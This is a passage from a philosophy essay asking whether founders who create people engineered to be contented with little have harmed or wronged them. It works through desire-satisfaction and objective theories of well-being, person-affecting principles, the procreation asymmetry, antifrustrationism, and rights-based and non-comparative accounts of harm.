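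One could try to avoid this result by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain would prefer not to have her desire for relief, so this revision would imply that her pain isn't bad for her. Parfit favors counting only global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You globally prefer not to be an addict, and that preference already takes your morning desires for the drug into account, so they needn't be counted again.

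Heathwood doubts the example because, on Parfit's own theory of pleasure, the injection must be pleasant if you want it while you are having it, yet the story stipulates that it isn't. Without that stipulation, Heathwood thinks Parfit is like a friend who introduces you to a food that you come to crave every day and can always get. He compares your regret to that of someone whose strict religious upbringing taught her to disapprove of innocent pleasures. He also finds the idea of a global preference obscure, since you could consider a single morning's injection as a whole.

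Critics of the settlement have more reason than Heathwood to like global preferences, because the settlers' days resemble the addict's. The founders created a taste for plain food and then satisfied it. If a settler regretted this when she thought about her life as a whole, we could discount her daily satisfaction and perhaps challenge premise 2 without leaving subjectivism. But she does not regret it. Founders who can give people a taste for plain food can presumably also give them a preference for living on plain food and for keeping that taste. The addict can object to her morning desires because she had a preference about her life before she was addicted. The settler got all her preferences from the founders, so she has no earlier preference on which to base an objection.

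This problem extends beyond the settlers. Suppose the founders have a hundred designs, ranging from people with hardly any curiosity to people who always want something new, and they build into each design a firm preference for living that way. Whichever design they choose, the resulting people will prefer their own way of living to the other ninety-nine. However carefully we ask these people whether they approve, their approval can't show that the founders chose well, because any of the designs would have produced it. We can call this the self-endorsement circle.

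Parfit gives a small example of the circle. He can spend the evening at a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and whichever he chooses, he will never regret it. If his lack of regret showed that he had the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He solves this by comparing the strength of the preferences. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening.

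That works for Parfit because he hasn't arranged how glad he will be. The founders can choose both what the settlers approve of and how strongly they approve of it. *The Desire Machine* mentions a similar principle, which the philosopher Krister Bykvist endorses, that one possible future life is better for you than another if you would want it more while living it. A designer who followed this principle would make the settlers adore their small rooms, and by its standard they would then be better off than an inventor who is half-dissatisfied with everything she makes.

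Parfit's preferred theory may even make the designer's work easier. A Summative theory requires her to give people what they want hour by hour, while a theory that counts only global preferences requires her to secure just one of them. She could create people who are exhausted and in pain all day but who have an unshakable preference for this life over every other, and the theory would imply that their lives go well. The theory also has trouble with people who have no global preferences. In discussing a different example of Parfit's, Heathwood imagines someone who takes things one day at a time. If the settlers were like that, there would be no preferences by which a purely global theory could judge their lives.

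One subjectivist response is to stop counting the satisfaction of wants that somebody created in order to satisfy them. The forum post on replaceable desires recommends a preference-affecting view, which favors satisfying preferences but is neutral about creating satisfied ones. This explains what is wrong with the addictive drug, because the new desire each morning doesn't count, while your wish not to be an addict does. On this view, the founders also get no credit for producing a million satisfied people. But the settlers still have no complaint, because the founders created all their wants and frustrated none of them.

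A coherence standard doesn't give the settlers grounds for complaint either. Some philosophers judge desires only by whether they fit together, so that nobody should want something and also want not to want it. *The Desire Machine* objects that a person with no desires would meet this standard perfectly. It also grants that, by this standard, a life spent entirely in the machine contains more well-being than a life spent entirely outside it. Coherence could give someone outside the machine a reason not to enter, because the desires she would acquire there do not grow out of the ones she has. The settlers, like people who had spent their whole lives in the machine, would have no such reason.

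### Evolution and upbringing

The founders can also point out that nobody chooses her own first wants. Natural selection gave us hunger, curiosity, jealousy and the wish for children because ancestors with these traits left more descendants, whether or not the traits made anyone's life go well. Parents and schools then give us further tastes. If the origin of the settlers' wants makes satisfying them worthless, the founders will say, satisfying ours is worthless too. Most of us would refuse a pill that turned us into settlers, but we would be judging by the wants we already have, as settlers do, so our refusal proves no more than a settler's refusal to become like us.

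The founders designed settlers to be cheap to keep, whereas natural selection had no purpose in shaping us. This may matter a lot when we judge the founders' conduct, but it seems to make no difference to how well a settler's life goes. Suppose a rare combination of genes gave a woman born elsewhere exactly the same mind as a settler, and she lived in the same kind of room and enjoyed the same days. It is hard to believe that her life would be better than the settler's. One might object that the settler was manipulated, and Parfit lists manipulation among the things that might be bad for people whether or not they mind it. But we normally manipulate someone by interfering with a mind she already has, and the settler had no mind when the founders chose.

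Another difference is that our wants are at least partly independent of our circumstances. Natural selection shaped our wants for warmth and company long before anyone built the houses we live in, so our satisfaction with a house is evidence about the house. The founders fixed their budget first and chose the settlers' wants to suit it. If they had been poorer, they would have chosen people content with even less, and the settlers would have sounded just as pleased. The founders therefore can't offer the settlers' contentment as proof that they provided generously. A subjectivist can agree, because she values satisfaction as what makes a life good, not as a sign of something else that does, and the settlers really are satisfied.

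The most important difference may be that evolution and upbringing shaped us untidily. Our wants conflict, and we meet and are curious about people who were brought up differently. As a result, many people have abandoned their parents' religion or politics. Voorhoeve thinks that we have a central interest in having the preferences we want to have, and that someone who didn't care about her own aims would miss the kind of commitment that goes into deep friendship or being an artist. He therefore proposes replacing preference satisfaction with a list of goods that includes whatever enables people to maintain or develop the tastes, values and aims they want to have.

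Even so, the settler meets much of this description. She wants to keep her tastes, and does. She has no prospect of coming to want anything else. I might regard that as a serious loss, but she doesn't, and only someone with an objective theory can call it a loss to her.

### What an objective theory finds missing

Parfit's list of things that might be good for people regardless of what they want includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. The settlers have little knowledge and develop few abilities, but they do have companions and work they like.

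The closest example in the literature to people engineered to be contented is John Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to keep counting. If a fully informed preference settles what is best for someone, counting could be best for him. Parfit notes that we may be unable to accept this, and that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave up a similar view for this kind of reason. Sidgwick held instead that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

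But the grass counter is wasting a talent. If the founders gave the settlers no talent for mathematics, the settlers aren't wasting one. An objective theorist then has to say that a settler's life is poorer for lacking something she could never have had, although we don't usually pity a hen for knowing no mathematics.

*The Desire Machine* makes this difficulty plain by proposing that a satisfied desire adds more to a person's well-being the more fitting it is, meaning the more its object deserves to be desired. The machine's users come to want every injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying such a desire does them little good. What is fitting can also depend on who has the desire, since dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want but not for its owner. The founders will reply that small rooms suit settlers as dog food suits dogs. If what suits a settler depends on the founders'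 plan, we are back in the self-endorsement circle. If it depends on her being human, then she is missing a great deal, because apart from a few traits she is like us. The standard would be much less clear for a designed mind with no natural relatives.

Parfit ends his appendix with a theory that combines the two sides. He suggests that what is good for someone may be to have things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting those same things, and that neither having them nor wanting them has much value alone. On this view, a settler's delight in her room counts for little, but her friendships count fully, because she has them and wants them. Giving her a library later would add almost nothing to her life, since she doesn't want to read. An ordinary deprived person can recover when her circumstances improve, but the founders' choice of the settler's wants limits how good her life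 can ever be.

None of this refutes premise 2 for the settlement as described. Even on a demanding objective theory, people with friends, enough to eat and work they enjoy have lives that contain enough good on balance. The premise is harder to defend if the founders also remove the companions and create people who spend eighty delighted years alone, counting blades of grass. On the combined theory, such a life would contain almost nothing good. An objective theorist who thinks it also contains serious evils, such as a lack of dignity or self-respect, could conclude that it is not worth living. She would then have to say of someone sincerely delighted with her life that it would have been better for her never to have had it. Few objective theorists will want to say this, and most will claim only that the founders could have created people with better lives.

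A subjectivist can claim that other people would have had better lives only if their wants would have been stronger or better satisfied. If she still dislikes what the founders did, she has to find fault with something other than the settlers' lives. The verdict depends on whether the contented person could have had other wants and on which theory of well-being is true.

| | Subjectivism about well-being | Objective theory of well-being |
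|---|---|---|
| Same person (later conditioning, and perhaps embryo editing) | Disputed. Any wants she had before the change count against it, and the wants she has now count in its favor. If she had none before, as with an edited embryo, the strength of her present satisfaction may make the change a benefit. | Comparative harm. She would otherwise have had goods such as knowledge and autonomy, so she has an ordinary ground for complaint even if she never uses it. |
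| Different person (embryo selection, and perhaps minds built from nothing) | No flaw to explain. She has what she wants and approves of wanting it, and no earlier or alternative wants of hers count against her life. | The ordinary non-identity problem. Her life lacks important goods, but it is worth living and she could not have had a better one. |

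## What person-affecting views say about creating contented people

Premise 2 is that the settlers' lives are worth living. Premise 3 is that, if so, creating them did not make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hardly anyone denies premise 3, but philosophers disagree about why it is true. Some think the founders did the settlers a favor by creating them. Others think it makes no sense to call this a favor, because the settlers would not otherwise have existed. This dispute affects how we should understand premise 4, the claim that nothing is wrong or worse unless it is worse for someone.

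### Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

The philosopher John Broome denies that it can be better for Ann, one of the settlers, to live than never to have lived. If it were, he argues, never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Ann for anything to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *The Value of Existence* that this argument would also show that a life of pure agony can't be worse for someone than never existing.

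They reply that Broome's conclusion doesn't follow. When we say that one state is better for Ann than another, we are relating the two states and Ann. The states here are her having a certain life and her never existing. Both are abstract, so they exist whether or not they come about, as a plan can exist though nobody carries it out. Ann is not abstract, and she exists only if she lives. Since she does live, all three exist, and her life can be better for her than never existing. If she had never lived, Ann would have been missing and the comparison could not have held. We can therefore say that never existing *is* worse for Ann without saying that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed.

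Broome's argument requires the principle that if one outcome is better for someone than another, then the other would be worse for her if it came about. This is true whenever she exists in both outcomes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the principle seems obvious in general only because we are used to such cases.

Comparing Ann's level of well-being with no level at all may still seem odd. Melinda Roberts, a philosopher who has long defended person-affecting ethics, avoids this by assigning a well-being of zero to people who never exist. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this nonsensical, because a person has to exist to be doing well, badly or neither. They ask us to imagine Ann's guardian angel, who cares only about Ann's interests. The angel would prefer a good life for Ann to no life, and no life to a miserable one, and she can have these preferences without assigning a level of well-being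 to non-existence. On this view, one outcome is better for Ann than another if we ought to prefer it for Ann's sake.

This blocks Broome's argument but doesn't show that existing is better for Ann. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concede that "for Ann's sake" may just mean "insofar as we care about what is better for Ann", which would make their account circular, although they think a circular account can still be informative. A skeptic could add that an angel who wants Ann to exist has no Ann to care about yet. The angel example is more persuasive when applied to misery, since it seems natural to wish for a tormented person's sake that she had never been born.

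In *On the social and personal value of existence*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) go further, arguing that never coming into existence can be worse for the person who would have had a good life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this would require persons to be abstract objects, which could not have bodies or be happy or sad. If Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve are right, premise 3 still stands, but premise 5, that nobody else loses, is false. Creating the settlers was worse for the million curious people who would otherwise have lived. However, creating those people would have been worse for the settlers, and either choice would have been worse for countless others whom the founders never considered.

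All these views hold that Ann is no worse off for having been created, but they differ over whether she is better off. This matters because a founder who can benefit people by creating them could presumably have benefited others more.

### The narrow principles

Parfit calls the part of premise 4 about outcomes the Narrow Telic Principle and the part about acts the Narrow Deontic Principle. To show how much they permit, he imagines that we all choose to live for a thousand years by a method that makes us unable to have children. Human history would end when we died. Under the narrow principles, this would not be bad, because there would be no later people for whom it was worse. Parfit thought these principles deeply mistaken, though not obviously so.

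Someone who accepts person-affecting principles can neither object to nor praise the founders of a settlement whose people are engineered to be contented. On these principles, neither the settlement nor a population with ordinary wants is worse than the other. The principles therefore would not support a claim by the founders that they chose the better outcome because settlers are so easily satisfied.

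The narrow approach becomes much harder to accept if, as Broome holds, existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe a choice between two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, all the later people have excellent lives, and in the other, the same number of different people have hellish ones. On Broome's position, the excellent future is not better for anybody, so a strict person-affecting theorist can't rank it above the hellish one. A defender of premise 4 can avoid this by saying that a hellish life is worse for someone than no life. But then she can't easily deny that a good life is better for someone than no life, and she has to explain why larger benefits to other possible people count for nothing.

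Boonin keeps only the deontic principle. According to Parfit, Boonin defends it by comparing a woman who, like Clare, could have waited to have a healthy child with someone who doesn't send a small sum to an aid agency that would use it to save a distant child. Most of us think it would be better to send the money but not wrong to keep it. Parfit replies that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and an alternative would not be worse for anyone, violate anyone's rights or have any other moral flaw.

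This reply works well against a woman who only has to take pills for a while, but less well against the settlement's founders, who chose contented people because they were cheaper to keep. Creating people with ordinary wants would have been worse for the founders, so Parfit's principle, as he states it, doesn't imply that they acted wrongly. If they could have made either population at the same cost, the principle would imply that choosing the contented one was wrong, provided that it really is much worse.

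### The wide principles

On a wide person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another if it would be less good for the people who would live in it than the other would be for the people who would live in that one, even if they are different people. Parfit considered such principles in *Reasons and Persons* but rejected them because they seemed to imply the Repugnant Conclusion, on which some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with very good lives. By 2017 he had come to believe that one of the wide principles helped to avoid that conclusion and was also the best solution to the non-identity problem. Wide principles, like total, average and critical-level principles, need a way to combine the benefits to many people. *Comparing whole populations when no one is worse off* discusses this question, which we can set aside while the two populations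 are the same size.

Suppose a life barely worth living scores zero, and an objective theorist gives an ordinary life 70 and Ann's life 50. Ann gained 50 from being created, but an ordinary person in her place would have gained 70, so the founders chose the outcome that was less good for people. A subjectivist might give Ann's life 90, because she has nearly everything she wants. On those figures, the founders did better by creating Ann than they would have by creating an ordinary person. Nothing in the wide view helps us choose between the two sets of figures.

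Even with an objective theory, a wide principle is not really an objection to contentment. Parfit imagines Sarah, who knows that any child of hers would die at forty after a life well worth living. Most people think she may have a child, but that it is wrong for Clare to have one with the same prospects. Both women do the same thing to their children, but in Parfit's view Clare acts wrongly because she could easily have had a different child who would live to eighty. Founders who could build only placid people would be in Sarah's position, and a wide principle would give no reason to stop them.

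Many people find the wide view too strong because it treats the benefit of being created much like any other benefit. Some reject the No-Difference View for what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View. On this view, our reason not to choose the worse-off population is weaker because the choice isn't worse for any of its members.

### The procreation asymmetry

Most people believe that it would be seriously wrong to conceive a child who would suffer terribly all her life, but few think that a couple who decide against having a happy child have ignored a strong moral reason. Frick (2014) defends this pair of beliefs in a doctoral thesis, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, and calls it the Normative Procreation Asymmetry. It holds that we have a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living, but that the fact that a person's life would be worth living is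 not by itself a moral reason to create her. The corresponding claim about outcomes is that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one doesn't make it better.

Public policy seems to reflect something similar. Broome, who has argued against the intuition for years but admits he still finds it compelling, notes that safer roads save people who then have children and grandchildren. These descendants' total well-being would far exceed that of the people saved, yet nobody counts it when deciding whether a safety measure is worth the money.

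It is hard to explain why happiness doesn't count in favor of creating someone if misery counts against it. Frick thinks this is hard only because philosophers tend to regard well-being as something to promote, which makes creating a happy person one more way to produce it. He holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing. He compares creating people with making promises. We have a strong reason to keep the promises we make, and therefore a reason not to make promises we will break, but we have no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. We can meet the requirement to keep our promises by making none. Similarly, we can meet the requirement that people's lives go well by creating nobody, but we violate it by creating someone miserable.

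On this account, the founders are like people who have made and kept a million promises that nobody asked them for. They have violated no requirement, but they can't justify the project by pointing to the happiness in the settlement. If the settlement had burdened its neighbors, the settlers' contentment could not have made up for that, though a founder who relied on a wide principle could argue that it did.

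Frick also has to explain why Clare should wait, since a child who lives to forty and a child who lives to eighty both have lives worth living. He adds a selection requirement, under which someone who is going to create one person or another has a reason to choose the one whose life would go better. This counts against the founders only if an ordinary person's life would go better than Ann's. Frick deliberately takes no side on what makes a life go well, and argues that the asymmetry holds whichever theory of well-being is true.

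Broome raised a further problem for the asymmetry about outcomes. If adding Ann at a welfare level of 50 leaves the world exactly as good as it was, and adding her at 70 does too, then a world with Ann at 50 is exactly as good as a world with Ann at 70, although the first is worse for Ann and better for nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts Broome's conclusion that this sort of neutrality is clearly false. Frick avoids the problem by deriving the goodness of outcomes from our reasons for choosing between them, which can depend on the other options available. He must therefore reject a version of the widely held assumption that the ranking of two outcomes can't change when a third becomes available. Broome's argument doesn't directly undermine the normative asymmetry, which concerns only our reasons.

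Roberts takes a related position in a draft of her book *Modal Ethics* (2018). She denies that we must create additional people, but argues that if we do, we must not leave them worse off when we could make them better off without unduly burdening others. On this view, the founders still had obligations to the settlers after establishing the settlement. A subjectivist will think there is little left to do for the settlers. An objective theorist may think the greatest improvement would be to awaken their curiosity against their wishes, but that would be later conditioning of the kind that seemed so easy to condemn.

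### Antifrustrationism

The philosopher Christoph Fehige applied a similar asymmetry to single desires instead of whole lives. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. He writes that what matters is that preferences "don't have a frustrated existence" (quoted on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* page).

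Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that tree were red. It's hard to believe we have done her a favor. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, uses the example to distinguish two kinds of desire theory. Proactive theorists think a person benefits from acquiring new satisfied desires, while reactive theorists think she can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires she already has.

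Dietz gives considerations on each side. In favor of the reactive theorists, he notes that beliefs have to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit our desires. Someone who rearranged the world to make her beliefs true would have misunderstood what beliefs are for, and changing our desires to match whatever we can get may seem like a similar kind of cheating. He also quotes Connie Rosati's remark that a person whom hypnosis or brain surgery has left caring about new things "has been made to fit them". Both points come close to describing what the founders did. But the person in Rosati's examples already had a character, which the hypnosis or surgery overrode, and the person who cheats gives up desires she already had. The settlers had no earlier character or desires.

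Dietz points out in favor of the proactive theorists that death seems very bad even for people with hardly any desires about their future, such as newborn babies, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers. A proactive theorist can say that death deprives them of the satisfied desires they would later have had, while a reactive theorist has more trouble explaining what they lose.

Antifrustrationists can account for another of Dietz's examples, in which somebody hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now surely does. Dietz thinks this is awkward for reactive theorists, because satisfying a manufactured desire seems to count after all. An antifrustrationist can say that the gift benefits her by sparing her a frustrated desire, and that the hypnosis and the gift together leave her where she started. She can say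 the same about Ann, whose founders gave her a taste for plain food and then fed her.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 ordinary people each have ten desires, eight satisfied and two frustrated, while 100 engineered people each have three desires, all satisfied. If all the desires are equally strong, an antifrustrationist subtracts one point for each frustrated desire and gives no points for satisfied ones. The last column of the table shows the result if we also add a point for each satisfied desire, as a simple proactive theorist would.

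| Population | Satisfied desires | Frustrated desires | Antifrustrationist score | Satisfied minus frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary people | 800 | 200 | −200 | 600 |
| 100 engineered people | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proactive theorist ranks the ordinary people first, but a designer can easily change the ranking by giving each engineered person seven satisfied desires instead of three, which raises their total to 700. The extra desires can be trivial. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such desires are a problem for desire theories of well-being in general, and a designer is in an unusually good position to exploit them. The antifrustrationist's ranking would not change, because the engineered people score zero however many satisfied desires they have.

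Antifrustrationists give the designer no credit for the satisfaction she has manufactured, which is what her critics wanted. But they also rank both the engineered people and an empty world above the ordinary people, even if the ordinary people are delighted to be alive. On this view, someone with ten thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated wish for a sunny wedding day would score −1, and a world without her would be better.

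An antifrustrationist can defend the ranking by arguing that the engineered people don't lose out by having 500 fewer satisfied desires, since none of them has the missing desires or minds their absence. The ordinary people do mind their 200 unmet desires. The same reasoning makes the procreation asymmetry attractive, so anyone who accepts the asymmetry should take this defense seriously.

The best reply is that Fehige should apply the asymmetry to whole lives, not to single desires. The two frustrated desires and the eight satisfied ones belong to the same person, who can reasonably accept two disappointments as part of wanting ten things. This is different from asking a miserable person to put up with her misery because somebody else is happy. We can therefore weigh satisfied desires against frustrated ones within each life, and then apply the asymmetry to the result. A life lowers the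 world's score if it contains more frustration than satisfaction, and otherwise adds nothing. The ordinary people, the engineered people and the empty world then all score zero. The designer still gets no credit, and we don't have to say that it would have been better if the ordinary people had never lived. If each of them had four satisfied desires and six frustrated ones, the population would again score −200.

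This reply has two drawbacks. It leaves the three outcomes tied, so anyone who thinks the ordinary people are the better choice needs something like Frick's selection requirement to break the tie. That brings back the last column of the table, which leaves room for trivial desires. Unlike antifrustrationism, the reply also allows new satisfactions to offset old disappointments within one life, so Kate's red tree could help to make up for a failed career.

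### Applying person-affecting reasoning to preferences

The preference-affecting view, which gives no credit for creating satisfied preferences, is meant to rule out this kind of compensation. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes how to construct such a view by applying the rules of a person-affecting view to preferences instead of persons, so the result depends on which rules we start with.

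A presentist counts only the preferences that exist now. The settlers have none when the founders are choosing, so she can't object to the settlement on their behalf, but she also can't object on behalf of people designed to be miserable. A necessitarian counts only the preferences that will exist whatever the founders do, and has the same problem. An actualist counts every preference that anyone does or will actually have, including the settlers' once the founders have decided to make them. But whichever people the founders make will approve of having been made, so the actualist runs into the self-endorsement circle. Roberts argues on other grounds that merely possible people have moral status, and that actualism about persons is therefore false. *Modal Ethics* credits Caspar Hare with refuting it as well.

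The forum post favors counting preferences that don't yet exist without treating their satisfaction as a reason to create them. This view explains well why it would be worse for Arneson to take his pill. It would also protect the settlers from having their curiosity awakened by force, though not from having been designed as settlers.

### Objecting to engineered contentment as such

A critic who objects to engineered contentment as such must object to a designer choosing what the settlers would want, apart from anything missing from their lives. None of the person-affecting views described here supports that objection. Suppose that evolution had filled an island with a million people like the woman whose genes happened to give her a settler's mind. A narrow or wide principle, the asymmetry and antifrustrationism would each evaluate them in the same way as the settlers, because each of these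 views depends only on how people fare or on which of their desires go unmet. A wide principle combined with an objective theory does imply that the founders chose the worse population, but it equally implies that the world would have been better if evolution had filled the island with curious people.

The origin of a want matters only on preference-affecting views, and only because some other want came before it. These views therefore support a strong objection to conditioning the settlers later, but no objection on the settlers' behalf to designing them to be contented from the start. A presentist could still object on behalf of people alive now who don't want such a population to exist. But that objection is about what the founders did to their contemporaries, and if those contemporaries were eager to have contented neighbors, the presentist would have to count that in the settlement's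 favor.

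## Can people be wronged without being made worse off?

On person-affecting views, the settlers had no complaint about their design. But we sometimes think an act wrongs a person no matter how well her life goes. If the founders wronged the settlers in a way like this, the part of premise 4 about acts is false, and we can no longer use the argument to excuse the founders.

### Conceiving a child in order to sell him

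Kavka imagined a couple who aren't planning to have children but would like a yacht. A rich man offers them $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, and they sign a contract they know they can't cancel. In *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), a blog post that retells the story, the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child would insist that his life is worth living, and he doesn't wish he had never been born. If the couple had turned down the money, he would never have existed. The premises that excused the founders seem to excuse the couple too, yet Kavka thought their conduct outrageous, and most people agree.

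This reaction doesn't seem to depend on some better-off child who might have taken his place. We think Clare should wait to conceive because she could then have a child who lives to eighty, but Bales notes that Kavka's couple would otherwise have had no children. His own judgment is just as strong if they couldn't have had any. The couple's offense looks like something they did to this child rather than a failure to bring about the best outcome. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) describe the non-identity problem as intractable for people who think the only relevant reasons in such cases are reasons to promote outcomes, but Kavka offered a reason of another kind.

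Kavka extended Immanuel Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means, so that it also forbids creating rational beings merely as means. He needed the extension because the child did not exist when the couple signed the contract, and they could not treat him in any way before he existed. They broke the extended rule by conceiving him only for the money. They would have broken it even if the child grew up to love his master, because the rule concerns their reasons for creating him, not his feelings about it.

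Whether the founders broke Kavka's rule also depends on their reasons. They broke it if they cared only about having a population to hold a mining claim. They may not have broken it if they wanted a thriving settlement and chose contented people because they couldn't afford to keep restless ones. Parents who pick the cheaper of two schools aren't using their child, and founders who choose the cheaper design needn't be using the settlers. Suppose one founder sincerely believes contentment is the best thing she can give anybody and would gladly have paid extra for it. She creates her settlers for their own sake, yet they are exactly like the other founders' settlers. Kavka's rule therefore gives us grounds to object to greedy designers, but not to engineered contentment itself.

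Kant himself demanded more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that he thought we can wrong people without using them, for instance by showing contempt for them, and that we must also treat them as ends in themselves. A critic could argue that the kindly founder fails here, since treating a rational being as an end includes leaving her some room to decide what to live for. That may be right, but it relies on a view about what rational beings ought to have, whether or not they want it.

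### Rights that nobody can fulfill

The philosopher James Woodward defended the broader claim that we can violate someone's rights without making her worse off. In an example he took from Robert Adams, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life but is still unfair to Smith. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward holds that this unfairness makes the refusal wrong regardless of its effect on Smith's other interests.

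Smith doesn't have to feel wronged to have been wronged. He may never learn why the agent turned him away, and he will be glad it happened when he hears of the crash. In a more ordinary example from Bales, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the restroom because he thinks she should eat something healthier. Even if the meal leaves her no worse off, he has overridden a decision that was hers to make.

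Such cases refute the claim that no act is wrong unless it is worse for someone. They do not show that the founders acted wrongly. Smith wanted a ticket and the wife wanted the dinner she had ordered, but the settlers had made no decision that the founders could override.

To argue that creating someone can violate his rights, Woodward compared creating people with making promises, as Frick later did for a different purpose. If you make promises to two people knowing you can't keep both, you wrong at least one of them, although neither had a claim on you beforehand. Similarly, a couple who create a child knowing nobody will honor one of his rights have wronged him, although he had no rights before he existed. The slave child has a right not to be a slave, and his parents knew his owner would violate it every day of his life.

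It is harder to name a right that goes unfulfilled in the settlement. The settlers are not slaves, and they have food, shelter and company. David Archard, who defends a similar view, appeals to the rights in the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which include education and a say in decisions that affect the child. The founders could honor both by building a school with a good library and holding a yearly meeting at which the children sincerely say they want nothing to change. If the right to education is only a right not to be kept out of the library, the founders would fulfill it even for children who will never want to go in.

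Doran Smolkin's account is more useful to a critic. As Bales summarizes it, you wrong a person by bringing her into existence if, roughly, your act causes her to lack some of the central goods that flourishing requires. Smolkin counts autonomy among these goods. On this account, the slave child's parents wronged him even if he never suffers or complains, because somebody else will run his life.

Autonomy might be on the list because people usually can't flourish without it, since most people who lack control over their lives are frustrated and afraid. The settlers are neither, so if that is the reason, they have no complaint under Smolkin's account. Or autonomy might be on the list because it is part of flourishing, so that a person without it isn't flourishing, however happy she feels. Bales takes this second view of any complex agent that matters morally, which lets him apply Smolkin's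 account to designed servants as well as human slaves.

An objective theorist could already say that people with ordinary wants would have had better lives than the settlers. Smolkin's account lets her add that the founders wronged the settlers themselves, without comparing them with people who never existed. But she also has to show that what the settlers' lives lack amounts to a wrong, because a life can lack something important without anyone having wronged the person living it. For example, few people with no ear for music would say their parents wronged them, even if music is one of the great goods of life.

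The usual objection to rights accounts also concerns this step. It involves an enslaved couple who have no hope of escape and whose child will certainly be a slave too. If a child's right not to be a slave makes it wrong for Kavka's couple to conceive, it seems to make it wrong for the enslaved couple as well, which is very hard to believe. Bales replies that people have a strong right to have children, because raising them gives many lives their meaning. He also suspects that Smolkin should require the creator to be responsible for the missing good. The enslaved parents didn't set up slavery, but the founders decided that the settlers would have no curiosity, so the founders alone are to blame if the settlers lack autonomy.

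Hallie Liberto answers the same objection by appealing to exploitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she asks whether created people have been unfairly treated in comparison with people who already exist. Kavka's couple gained a yacht at their child's expense, while the enslaved couple gained nothing unfairly. The founders saved a great deal of money, but not obviously at the settlers' expense, since each settler has as much as she wants. The settlers got less than the founders kept for themselves if we measure fair shares by resources, but probably more if we measure them by satisfaction.

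### Harm without a comparison

Elizabeth Harman changes the definition of harm instead of separating wrongs from harms. She thinks you harm someone if you cause them to be in a bad state, such as pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death, whether or not you make them worse off. On this definition, Clare harms the child she conceives now, because the child will have a disease. Harman adds that the benefits of the child's life don't justify this harm if Clare could have given similar benefits to another child without the harm.

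This claim about non-comparative harm has a good deal in its favor. Even philosophers who think that all harm is comparative have to count a child's pain when they work out whether his life is worth living, so they can hardly say that the pain doesn't matter. Most courts, however, have rejected suits for "wrongful life", in which a child born with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical professionals whose negligence led his parents to conceive or bear him. They have done so because the law of negligence requires that the defendant made the plaintiff worse off.

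One objection to Harman's definition of harm is that it blurs a distinction we need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts opening a person's chest for no reason with opening it during heart surgery that saves her life. On Harman's definition, both acts are harms. Harman can reply that only the surgeon has a justification, which seems fair, but Parfit doubted whether a harm that leaves someone no worse off is a harm in any morally relevant sense.

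The settlers feel little pain or discomfort. If only states that feel bad count as bad states, the founders have harmed the settlers less than ordinary parents harm their children, who will experience boredom, envy and heartbreak. A critic of the founders must therefore appeal to a bad state on Harman's list that need not hurt, such as disability. Someone born without a sense of smell might never miss it and still have a disability, and perhaps someone without curiosity has one too.

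To defend this, we need a standard of what people should be able to do. Eduardo Rivera-López holds that creating a child harms him if his quality of life will fall below some normal threshold, even if his life is worth living. If "normal" is defined by a settlement of a million placid people, their placidity doesn't put them below the threshold. If it is defined by human beings generally, the settlers are below it in curiosity but well above it in satisfaction, so we still have to decide which counts. No such standard exists for a mind built from nothing.

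Bonnie Steinbock doubts that creating people with unavoidable flaws harms them, but she thinks it can still wrong them. She sets a decent minimum, which a life meets only if it holds a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as the ability to experience pleasure, to learn, and to have relationships with others. The settlers seem to meet this minimum. They have plenty of pleasure and close companions, and they learn their work and one another's names, although they are not interested in learning much more. Other philosophers would draw the line at average well-being, which the settlers easily reach if satisfaction is what counts. Others would ask whether the child will face unusual or severe hardships, and the settlers face none that they would recognize.

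Whether the founders harmed the settlers may also depend on how they made them. Matthew Hanser argues that some choices in non-identity cases cause a hardship, while others only cause a person who has it to exist. Founders who edited out an embryo's curiosity plainly caused the lack. Founders who chose an embryo that already had genes for placidity are more like matchmakers, who may know that a couple's children will be short but don't make them short. A critic who relies on non-comparative harm might therefore have to say that the founders who edited embryos harmed the settlers and those who selected embryos did not, though the two groups of settlers could be just alike. The origin view of identity suggested the same division.

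### Burdens that nobody agreed to

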